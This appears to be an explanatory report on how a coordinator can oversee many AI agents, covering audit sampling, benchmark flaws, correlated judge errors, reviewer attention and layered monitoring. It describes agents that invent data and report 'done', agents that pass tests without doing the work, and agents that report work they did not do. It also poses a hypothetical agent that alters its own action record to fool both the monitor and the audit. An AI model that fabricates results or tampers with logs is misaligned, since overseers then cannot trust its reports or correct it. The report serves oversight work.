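If 2% of the records are wrong, 50 checks find an error 64% of the time, and it takes 149 checks to reach 95%. That is the difference between two and a half hours of work and about seven and a half. (The formula allows the same record to come up twice. Without repeats, about 140 checks would be enough for a batch of 1,000.)

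The formula also assumes that the checker recognizes every error it looks at. If it misses a share m of them, the chance of finding at least one becomes 1 − (1 − p(1 − m))ⁿ. With a miss rate of 20%, the 50 checks find an error only 55% of the time.

The coordinator can learn more from the same 50 checks by spreading them across the agents, because errors often cluster in one agent's work.

| What went wrong | Chance of finding an error with five checks per agent | With 50 checks drawn from all 1,000 records |
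|---|---|---|
| One agent invented all 100 of its records | 100% | 99.5% |
| One agent invented half its records | 97% | 92% |
| One agent invented its last ten records | 41% | 39% |
| 2% of every agent's records are wrong | 64% | 64% |

A random sample of 50 records from the whole table includes five of agent 7's on average, but about 11% of the time it includes two or fewer. Sampling five records from each agent guarantees five of agent 7's without adding any checks. The advantage is larger when the sample is small. Checking one record from each of the ten agents is certain to catch an agent that invented all its records, while checking ten drawn from the whole table catches it only 65% of the time.

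Neither method does well when an agent invents only its last ten records. If the coordinator suspects that tools may break partway through, it should include the last record of each batch among the five it checks. It should pick the other four at random, without letting the agents know in advance which ones. It should also check the records that an agent says it trusts least, in addition to these five.

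The error rate can be substantial even when a sample contains no errors. In an audit of AI code review, *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) reports no disagreements in 40 checks, but notes that the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 7% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). For 50 checks with no errors, the limit is about 6%, or nearly 60 wrong records in the table. For five such checks on one agent, it is about 45%. Five checks per agent are therefore a good way to find a broken agent, but passing them is weak evidence that an agent is accurate.

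Rare faults get through even large samples. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write the same program many times and kept the 48 versions that passed 200 random tests. On a million further inputs, these versions failed an average of 387 times. A program with that failure rate has only about a 7% chance of failing at least one of 200 random tests.

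### Work that passes its tests

Programming is the best field for studying automatic tests because software projects have so many of them. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source projects. An agent receives a description of a fault and writes a patch (a code change) to fix it. The patch counts as working if it passes hidden tests.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares SWE-bench's automatic tests with expert review. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how strict the reviewers were. On average, a model scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged its patches than when the tests did.

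Some of the rejected patches were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the code or didn't fix the fault at all. The adjustment for strictness matters because the maintainers accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written patches that the projects had adopted. The agents also had just one attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise a patch after comments. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better. Even so, the tests were not an adequate audit, because a coordinator who relied on them would have accepted a lot of work that the projects didn't want.

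Tests can also reject good work. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 of the same benchmark's problems that one model often failed, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct patch that used any other name failed.

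METR found far fewer valid fixes that failed the tests. Its maintainers reviewed rejected patches for 27 problems and found a valid fix among them for only one problem. The two results are compatible because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, where bad tests are most likely to be the reason. METR's sample was also small and covered three projects.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. The best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark, and those passes don't mean much.

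For a coordinator, the worst flaw in a test is checking too little, because that lets unfinished work through. For 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks, engineers chose this as the main problem more often than any other. OpenAI's AI reviewers, with a researcher making the final decision, identified it in only 4.1%. But the engineers' review was labor-intensive, with five engineers examining each of 286 suspicious tasks, or 1,430 reviews in total.

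An agent can also pass a test without doing the work the test is meant to measure. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce parts of SWE-bench Verified from memory, including some of the original fixes. In the filings job, a test that requires a number in every field is even easier to pass, because any number will do. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had found a similar gap in their scorer.

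A coordinator can make tests harder to pass without doing the work correctly by hiding some of them and storing them where the agents can't edit them. It can also plant a few known failures, such as ten made-up records, and count how many a test catches to roughly estimate the test's miss rate before relying on it.

### Right answers, wrong methods

Sometimes an agent gets a correct result in the wrong way. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. The copied code may have worked, but it didn't show that the models could write it themselves, and in a real job the copying might break a licence or an instruction.

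In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) found a way to detect answers that don't come from the data. They took 18 biology questions that agents were supposed to answer by analysing measurements of single cells. For each question, they removed the evidence for the answer from one copy of the data files and changed it in another copy to point to a different answer. An agent got full credit only if it answered the original question correctly, reacted to the missing evidence, and changed its answer when the evidence changed.

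Agents running on three Claude models answered 95% of the original questions correctly. They also answered 83% correctly with no data, and only 41% of their answers earned full credit. In one run, an agent noticed that the gene it needed, PECAM1, wasn't in the dataset. It answered PECAM1 anyway because that was "the only option left", and the benchmark marked this as correct.

Prior knowledge seems to explain much of this. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with codes in ten of the tasks, agents followed the reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. The multiple-choice format probably contributed too, since an agent could rule out the other options. Adding the option "the provided data are insufficient" cut the credit agents got for unsupported answers by more than half. The set has only eighteen questions, but the agents ran on recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6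 Sol.

AI judges didn't solve the problem. They read a condensed record of each analysis, but they also had the original answer key and didn't know that the data had changed. When one agent followed the reversed data and another ignored them, the judges usually scored the second agent higher. The judges did much better after Zhang and Li told them to grade whether the answer followed from the data.

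The same test would work on the filings. The coordinator could give each agent one altered filing in which a well-known retailer's revenue is 4,700 instead of 4,200. An agent that reads the document will report 4,700, an agent that relies on memory will report 4,200, and agent 7 will probably report something else. The coordinator has to change the figure everywhere in the document, or a careful agent may rightly report a contradiction. It also has to restore the real record afterwards. Details like file names can also reveal the change. While Zhang and Li were developing their test, one agent worked out what they had swapped from a file name left inside the compressed data.

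Checking the finished table can't reveal harm that an agent did along the way. For example, an agent with a broken file reader might upload confidential documents to a free conversion website and still get every figure right. To catch this, the coordinator has to read the action record and look at what else has changed, such as files, account settings and spending.

### How much a second agent adds

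A second agent's check of the first agent's work is less independent the more often the two make the same mistakes.

Knight and Leveson studied this question in 1986, when they had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-warning program. Different versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if the programmers' mistakes had been unrelated.

Ron and colleagues repeated this experiment with AI agents. Two or more of their 48 programs failed together on 429 inputs. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 115. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the instructions. Taking a majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131, and about two thirds of the possible groups of three never failed.

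*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gain in a broader test of 12 models on 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, less than half the improvement expected from independent programs. Groups of programs written by a single model achieved less than 30% of the expected improvement.

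Models share mistakes outside programming too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

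Numerical guesses follow the same pattern. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models estimate quantities that they couldn't look up. The errors in two estimates had a correlation of 0.91 when the same model made both, and 0.59 when different models made them. If a checking agent, like agent 7, can't read the filing and guesses the revenue, the two guesses may be fairly close, and a coordinator could take the agreement as confirmation.

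Researchers often summarize shared errors as an effective number of votes. If k judges have an average error correlation of r, the panel contains about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/r, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

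Kohli's task probably makes models look worse than they would on filings. He chose many sentences that people disagree about, and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. A revenue figure in a filing leaves less room for interpretation. But other panels had similar results. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges to check product descriptions for online shops, and they were equivalent to about 2.6.

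The correlation also affects how likely a single second opinion is to catch a mistake. Suppose two agents each judge whether records are right or wrong, and each misjudges 10% of them. If their errors have a correlation of r, the chance that the second agent is wrong where the first is wrong is 0.1 + 0.9r.

| Second agent | Error correlation | Chance that it makes the first agent's mistake |
|---|---|---|
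| Fully independent | 0 | 10% |
| From a different model family | 0.34 | 41% |
| From the same model family | 0.53 | 58% |

The two correlations come from *SynthAVE*, and the 10% is made up for the example. With these numbers, a checker from another family catches 59% of the first agent's mistakes, not the 90% one might expect. Such a checker is still worth having, particularly if it is cheap.

The evidence is less clear on whether using a different model family always helps. Kim, Garg and their co-authors also found that models from the same company share more errors, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found no consistent effect of family, and the study of numerical guesses found none. Choosing a checker from another company is a sensible precaution, but it may not help. Giving the checker a different file reader is probably more important.

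A checker's confidence isn't a reliable sign that its verdict is correct. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at essay-grading and similar cases where one model was most confident and wrong. In these cases, other models gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with an expected 50%.

Disagreement between agents is more useful than agreement. In the test on Colombian law, a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so in most of its mistakes the vote had outvoted a correct answer. A coordinator who opened the source whenever the models disagreed would have caught nearly all of the vote's mistakes, though it might have had to do so quite often.

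### Work with no cheap test

Some results have no source to compare them with. If the coordinator asks which of the 1,000 companies is the best investment, nobody can check the answer for years. A literature review or a plan for a new product has the same problem. The coordinator can check the parts that do have a source, such as figures and quotations. A memo can get those right and still give bad advice, so the coordinator can ask an expert to judge the rest.

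An agent's past performance is only a partial substitute for checking its work. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) argues that people can at best assess an agent's behaviour by trying it out and looking at its average performance, because the agent responds to each situation differently. An average doesn't show whether a given memo is one of the bad ones. The other option is to examine how the agent reached its conclusion, but its written reasoning is usually too long for a person to read in full.

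In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) used a language model to do that reading. They ran agents built on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific fields, most of them in chemistry and materials science. In one task, the agent had to identify the metals in a simulated solution by adding chemicals and watching for colour changes.

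The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step in a sample of the runs by what the agent was doing, such as forming a hypothesis, testing it, gathering evidence or changing its mind. The model also marked which steps depended on which. This turned each run into a diagram that a program could search for good and bad habits. For example, if an agent gathered evidence that no later step used, the program counted that evidence as ignored.

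| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Gathered evidence and ignored it | 68% |
| Made a claim that it never tested | 53% |
| Never changed its mind | 71% |
| Changed its mind after contrary evidence | 26% |
| Used several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports 619 labelled runs and describes the 68% as runs in which the agent ignored evidence at least once. The 26% doesn't mean that agents ignored contrary evidence the other 74% of the time, because an agent whose first idea was right had no reason to change its mind.

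The labels seem fairly reliable. On 25 runs that people also labelled, the model's labels matched theirs 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than people's labels matched each other. But the method depends on what agents write, so if an agent used a result without mentioning it, the diagram would wrongly show that evidence as ignored. All three models are more than a year old.

Ignored evidence is a weak sign that a particular answer is wrong. Agents ignored evidence most often in routine tasks, such as setting up a simulation (82% of runs), and least often in tasks that required investigation (60%), yet they did best on the routine tasks.

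Ríos-García and colleagues argue that checking only the outcomes can't detect these failures, and that a result isn't justified if the process behind it was unsound. That goes too far for the filings, because a figure that matches the filing is correct however the agent found it. The argument is stronger when the coordinator checks a few results and trusts the rest, because an agent that was right by luck may be wrong next time. In the two hardest chemistry tasks, the chance that an agent would succeed on every attempt fell below 5% within four to six attempts.

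## How many agents one person can oversee

Checking five filings from each of ten agents takes one person about two and a half hours. The same person also handles questions, alarms and requests for approval, which limits how many agents they can supervise.

### The fan-out formula

Researchers studied this limit with robots long before companies ran teams of AI agents. Olsen and Wood called the number of robots that one person can control at once the fan-out. Crandall and Goodrich looked at how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops too far. The usual formula divides this unattended running time, N, by the attention time that each visit takes, A, and adds one:

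fan-out = N / A + 1

Suppose an agent can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of review. During those 20 minutes, a person has time to review five other agents, so they can oversee six in all.

People also need time to remember what an agent was doing. If this takes 2 minutes, each visit takes 6 minutes and the fan-out falls to 20/6 + 1, or about 4. Cummings, who studied operators of several unmanned aircraft, also counted the time that vehicles spend waiting for the operator. If each agent waits another 4 minutes on average, the fan-out becomes 20/10 + 1, or 3.

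### What the formula leaves out

The formula only works if the coordinator knows how long an agent can safely run alone. Agent 7 could work for an hour without asking for help, but it needed attention from its first blank page on. A coordinator who used the full hour as N would calculate far too high a fan-out.

Running times also vary widely. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a typical stretch of work by Anthropic's Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of stretches lasted more than 45 minutes. If each stretch took 4 minutes to review, the fan-out would be barely more than 1 for a typical stretch and about 12 for a 45-minute one. Newer models probably run for longer.

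Longer runs don't necessarily let one person supervise more agents, because there is more to review at the end. If every five minutes of work takes one minute to review, the fan-out is 6 however long the agent runs. Longer runs do save some of the time spent recalling what each agent was doing. If that adds 2 minutes to each review, a 20-minute run gives a fan-out of about 4.3 and a 100-minute run about 5.5. But if something goes wrong early in a long run, the agent has more time to do damage before anyone checks.

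Waiting matters less for many AI agents than for aircraft, which burn fuel while they wait. The filings don't change while a finished batch waits for review, so a coordinator with a fan-out of four can still run ten agents at once if someone eventually has time to review all ten batches.

### Attention at Anthropic

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, published by the company, that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. They describe human attention as the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, and if that output doubled, reading it would take the whole week.

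Employees have responded by doing what the company calls "meta-work", such as monitoring agents and building tools that show what the agents are doing. Inc. Russia, citing the same study, reports that the share of interactive sessions spent on meta-work rose from 10% to 22%. That share doesn't measure how much time employees spend managing agents.

Press accounts disagree about how long agents wait for people. Inc. Russia reports that agents spend 80% of session time waiting for a person. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) instead attributes 80% of session delays to waiting for human input, which could be much less time. Either way, some of the waiting may be harmless, for example if an employee leaves a session open overnight.

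### What reviewers miss

Fan-out measures how many agents a person has time to visit, but not whether the person will notice what is wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, February 2026) reports three studies that tested this, with 12 people in each. The participants all worked at a large technology company, and they either supervised Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that can operate a web browser, or reviewed its finished work.

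In one study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family that visits the Seattle Aquarium four times a year would save with annual passes. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, much as agent 7 made up its revenue figures. Three people noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer.

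Ordering a pizza went better, failing in only one of nine attempts. In that attempt, the person also wanted garlic puffs and fries. The agent logged that it had added three items to the cart, and the person believed it, but the browser showed only two. During the aquarium task, another participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website, but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

The researchers then tried three ways to summarize the agent's work: a flowchart of its steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. The checklist took the longest, at nearly nine minutes per task. The researchers tested each type of summary on different tasks, which may explain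 some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a reasonable process and still carry out a step badly.

For the last study, the researchers combined the checklist with the agent's full log and linked each item to the evidence. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half with this interface and half with the original one.

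| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The gain in accuracy is two more correct judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, missing about 46%, so the gain came from people rejecting fewer correct answers.

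The rise in confidence is worrying because it was largest when people were wrong. The new interface put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent itself reported meeting, and the researchers suspect that these ticks made people more confident. The study had only 12 participants, so the results are uncertain and the time saved could be due to chance. If the saving is real, it would raise the fan-out for agents with 20-minute runs from about 5.4 to 6.2, but people would miss just as many errors.

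### How developers ration their attention

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents, and published the study, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, in June 2026. Twelve of the developers worked at the same company as the researchers.

The developers rarely watched agents work. They spent more effort planning the work with the agent and reviewing the results, and some also set detailed limits beforehand. The researchers suspect that live monitoring seemed unnecessary because the developers gave agents small tasks that the agents finished quickly. The same habits might not be enough for an agent that runs for hours.

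Correcting an agent's work could take longer than the fan-out formula suggests. When an agent fixed a problem, developers felt they had to review all the code again, because the agent might have changed something else. A task with three rounds of corrections could therefore need four full reviews.

To save time, developers used four shortcuts:

- They treated the agreed plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done.
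- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the agent's output and explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know enough to judge its work.

These shortcuts are understandable but risky. In METR's study of code patches, maintainers would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. One developer felt reassured when two agents gave similar answers, although models often make the same mistakes. It was more sensible to match the effort of checking to the stakes. One developer approved every line of code that other people's systems relied on, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes.

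Knowing what to look for is also hard. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about how agents had handled tasks and sorted 6,623 reported failures into 23 types. The most common complaint, at 15.4%, was that an agent kept running without making progress. A time limit can catch that without human attention.

Seventy-three experienced users then rated short scenarios of these failures. They generally expected the types they rated as more serious to be harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing. These types included agents bypassing security controls, taking major steps without asking, and reporting work they hadn't done.

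The ratings are opinions about scenarios, and about half came from people who hadn't experienced the failure or hadn't noticed it. But the study does show that relying on memory misses some types of failure. When Mittal and colleagues asked participants to recall a failure without prompts, the participants' answers covered only 14 of the 23 types. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery, though 13 of the 16 people who later rated it were familiar with it. A coordinator should therefore work from a written list of possible failures instead of checking only for the ones that come to mind.

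### Automation bias and approval fatigue

People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. An agent can also ask for permission so often that its user stops paying attention to what they are approving, which is called approval fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that both make human oversight less reliable, and that overseeing agents gradually erodes the skills people need to do it.

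In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and loses track of what is happening. But the operator still has to step in when something unusual goes wrong, which is when practice matters most. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may make this worse if they train agents on users' approvals. A tired user approves whatever is easy to skim, so the agent may learn to write confident summaries that discourage careful review.

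Much of their evidence comes from settings other than overseeing AI agents. To support the claim about lost skills, they cite studies of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies, people who wrote essays with a chatbot, and operators of older automated systems. For approval fatigue, they cite a post by Anthropic, a working paper, an anonymous author's website, and a 2013 study of boredom among people supervising unmanned vehicles. These sources are weak support for a claim about AI agents, though the effect is plausible.

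The evidence for automation bias is somewhat better. Mitchell and colleagues cite the interviews with developers, one of whom said of unfamiliar software, "I never used it, so yes you are right!" (Passi co-wrote both papers.) The Microsoft studies also show people accepting wrong answers from an agent. The laboratory observations in Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* are about AI agents too. But none of this shows that a person gets worse at reviewing agents over a day or a year. To test that, researchers would have to plant errors at different times and count how many each reviewer caught.

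People may also adapt as they gain experience. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data suggesting that experienced users let agents act without approval more often but also interrupt them more often. These users may be supervising agents differently rather than less, although the data don't show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

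Some of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues list are easy enough to try without waiting for better evidence. A reviewer can look up the revenue in a filing and write it down before seeing the agent's figure, so that the agent's answer can't influence theirs. The coordinator can also plant known errors to test the reviewer, as airports do by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. If the reviewer starts missing them, they should take a break or let someone else take over. Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance that employers could misuse.

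Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, which includes staying alert to automation bias and being able to override the system. The requirement applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Copying figures from filings would probably not count as high-risk.

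### An alarm budget

A coordinator can work out in advance how many alarms a monitor will produce and whether anyone has time to review them. Suppose ten agents take a total of 2,000 actions a day, and a monitor checks every action with a false alarm rate of 1%. It will raise 20 false alarms a day, which will take an hour to review at three minutes each.

| Agents | Actions a day | False alarms a day | Time to review them |
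|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 20 | 1 hour |
| 50 | 10,000 | 100 | 5 hours |
| 100 | 20,000 | 200 | 10 hours |

If five of the 2,000 actions are bad and the monitor catches four of them, five of every six alarms are still false. A reviewer who sees this every day may start to dismiss alarms without checking them.

The coordinator sets the highest acceptable false alarm rate by dividing the number of false alarms a person can examine properly in a day by the number of actions the agents take in a day. If a person can examine 20 false alarms a day and each agent takes 200 actions a day, the rate can be as high as 1% for ten agents, but only 0.2% for 50. Making a monitor less sensitive usually lowers its false alarm rate, but it also raises its miss rate.

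A less sensitive monitor can be safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with two systems that send a person requests to approve an agent's actions. One sends five requests, and the person reads each carefully. The other sends hundreds, and by the three-hundredth the person approves a harmful action without thinking.

This could happen with monitors. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a sensitive monitor flags 95% of bad actions but raises so many alarms that the reviewer recognises only half of the bad actions it flags. Together they stop about 48% of bad actions. A less sensitive monitor flags only 80%, but the reviewer has time to look properly and recognises 90% of those, so they stop 72%. The coordinator can find out which monitor works better for its own team by planting errors and counting how many the monitor and reviewer catch together.

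The software can also reduce the number of alarms without missing more problems. It can combine alarms that have the same cause, so that agent 7's 100 blank pages produce one alarm instead of 100. It can interrupt the reviewer only for serious problems and list minor ones for someone to sample later, since storing the full record costs little.

A coordinator may not notice when a team goes over its alarm budget. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin well before anything visibly fails. One sign is that reviews get shorter while the share of approvals stays the same.

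### When an agent should stop and ask

Requests for permission use the same attention as alarms, so the coordinator also needs a rule for when agents should ask.

| Rule | Example from the filings job | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before every action | May I open filing 612? | Produces more requests than anyone can read |
| Ask before certain kinds of action | May I upload this filing to a conversion website? | Misses problems that nobody listed |
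| Ask when unsure | The filing gives two revenue figures. Which one do you want? | Fails if the agent doesn't realise it should be unsure |
| Stop when the software detects a problem | The file reader has returned three blank pages | Works only for problems someone anticipated |

Anthropic opposes mandatory approval of every action because it adds friction without necessarily improving safety, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its agent tool calls*. Anthropic sells agents and benefits if they run with fewer interruptions, but the arithmetic supports its position here, since even one approval request per filing would mean 1,000 requests.

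Having agents ask only when they are unsure relies on them to judge their own uncertainty well. TechRadar reports that Claude asks about twice as many questions on complex tasks as on simple ones, which is somewhat encouraging but doesn't show that it asks the right questions. An agent that filled in figures without noticing the blank pages would have no reason to ask.

A coordinator can make the choice more precise by comparing costs. If an agent's decision has a chance p of being wrong, a mistake costs L, and the person would catch a share q of wrong decisions, asking is worthwhile when

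p × q × L > c

where c is the cost of the interruption. Suppose the interruption takes 4 minutes and a mistake would take two hours to repair. If the person catches every wrong decision, the agent should ask when the chance of a mistake is above about 3%. If the person catches only half, it should ask only above about 7%. When an action is irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file, L is so large that asking makes sense even for a small chance of error.

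The formula treats each question separately, but every question can tire the person and lower q for the next one. The agent also has to estimate p, which is hard when it doesn't know what it has overlooked.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) treats oversight as a game between an agent and a person. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the person chooses whether to trust it or check. The person's choice matters only if the agent asks, since an agent that chooses to act goes ahead regardless. When the agent asks, checking can lead to a correction or stop the agent, but asking gives no protection if the person doesn't check.

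Overman and Bayati study a game between one agent and one person. They prove that, under certain conditions on how closely the two's interests line up, an agent that benefits from acting more independently won't make the person worse off by doing so. A coordinator may not be able to tell whether those conditions hold. In a simulation on a small grid, the agent learned to ask in risky situations and the simulated person learned to check when necessary. The game doesn't cover ten agents competing for one person's attention.

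Users seem to mind unnecessary questions less than missing ones. In Mittal and colleagues' Reddit data, complaints about agents that took major steps without asking were more than three times as common as complaints about agents that asked too much. Survey participants also rated asking too much as one of the least serious failures. But each participant judged only a single scenario, and might have been more annoyed by a hundred unnecessary questions a day.

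The way an agent asks also matters. Some participants in the Microsoft studies wanted more questions from the agent, preferably all in one interruption. Several also wanted to suggest an alternative instead of accepting or rejecting the agent's proposal. Amazon's service for building agents lets people do this by changing the details of an action before it goes ahead. The rest of the team can keep working while an agent waits for an answer. OrchVis, for example, pauses only the work that the answer affects.

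If the coordinator settles units and currencies before the filings job starts, an agent would need to interrupt only for an unreadable filing, an action outside its task, or a choice that affects many records. The software's check for blank pages would catch agent 7's problem even if the agent never asked about it.

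## Combining the checks and acting when one fails

A rule that flags blank pages would catch agent 7, but not an agent that copied the wrong year's revenue. Every check has gaps like this, so a coordinator needs several checks that miss different things.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Cost | Delay | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status question | Whether the agent can reply, and any fault it admits | Faults the agent didn't notice or doesn't mention | Almost nothing | Seconds | The agent |
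| Structured self-report | Assumptions, doubtful records and specific claims to check | Whatever the agent doesn't know or leaves out | Little, plus time to check the claims | Minutes | The agent |
| Action record | Blank results, forbidden actions, odd messages | Misread pages and unrecorded channels | Cheap to store, expensive to read in full | Seconds for a simple rule, hours for a full reading | Whoever runs the agents' software |
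| Chain of thought | Sometimes, why the agent did something | Anything the agent did without writing it down | A second model's computing time | Seconds to minutes | The model's provider |
| Internal activity | Patterns that a tool can recognise, perhaps including guesses | Most honest mistakes | High to build, low to run | Seconds once the tool exists | Whoever runs the model |
| Audit of results | Wrong results, whatever caused them | Errors in records nobody opened, and harm done along the way | A few minutes per record | Until there is a result to check | Whoever holds the source |

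### What three checks add up to

The earlier calculation for a single reply of "done" can include more checks. It needs some assumptions, and apart from the 62.5%, the numbers are made up:

- 10% of agents fail.
- 62.5% of failed agents say "done", as in the experiments with a broken file reader, and so do all sound agents.
- A monitor gives one verdict per agent. It misses 20% of failed agents and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones.
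- Half of a failed agent's records are false. An auditor opens five at random and recognises every false one.
- Whether a failed agent gets past one check has no bearing on whether it gets past the others.

With 100,000 agents, the checks would work out like this:

| Agents that remain | Failed | Sound | Chance that one of them has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents | 10,000 | 90,000 | 10% |
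| Those that say "done" | 6,250 | 90,000 | 6.5% |
| Those that also raise no alarm | 1,250 | 85,500 | 1.4% |
| Those that also have five correct records | 39 | 85,500 | 0.05% |

The same result comes from multiplying the odds of failure, which start at one to nine, by one factor per check. Each factor is the share of failed agents that pass the check divided by the share of sound agents that pass it:

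(1/9) × (0.625/1) × (0.20/0.95) × (0.5⁵/1) ≈ 0.0005

Without the question, the final figure would be about 0.07% instead of 0.05%, so the reply adds little. The reply divides the odds of failure by 1.6, while the silent monitor divides them by almost 5 and the audit by 32.

The audit's large effect depends on how the agent fails. If a failed agent invents only the last ten of its 100 records, five random checks usually miss them, and the chance that an agent has failed despite passing every check is about 0.8%. The original result also covers only one agent. Under the same assumptions, if all ten agents pass every check, the chance that at least one has failed is about 0.5%.

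### When two checks share a weakness

The calculation is too optimistic if one fault can get past two checks. Suppose the monitor reads agent 7's action record, and the auditor compares the table with page text saved in the same record instead of opening the filings. If agent 7 can edit that record, it can put its invented figures into the saved text, and the batch will pass both checks.

| Share of failed agents saying "done" that alter their record | Chance of failure after all three checks |
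|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 3.4% |
| 100% | 6.5% |

If only one failed agent in ten does this, the remaining risk is about 16 times higher. If they all do it, the monitor and the audit provide no evidence beyond the agent's reply. In the Hugging Face incident, about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, though those agents were in a very unusual situation.

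Auditing more records hardly helps if agents can alter them. If one in ten failed agents altered its record, auditing 50 records instead of five would lower the risk only from 0.73% to 0.69%. If the auditor opened five filings instead of the records, the risk would fall to about 0.06%, even though an altered record could still fool the monitor.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies abroad, recommends using several independent monitors to compare agents' reports with system logs. It also recommends preventing agents from writing to the logs and having a person review any request to delete logs.

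Checks can also share a weakness without any tampering, for example when they rely on the same broken file reader. For each pair of checks, a coordinator can ask which single fault both would miss, and then change the tool, data source or person behind one of them.

### An order of work for the filings

The order of the checks doesn't change the final figure, because the factors multiply, but it does affect the total effort. The coordinator should therefore run the easy checks on everything and save the laborious ones for a sample and for whatever the easy checks flag.

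1. Before the job starts, the coordinator settles the units and has each agent open a filing whose contents it knows.
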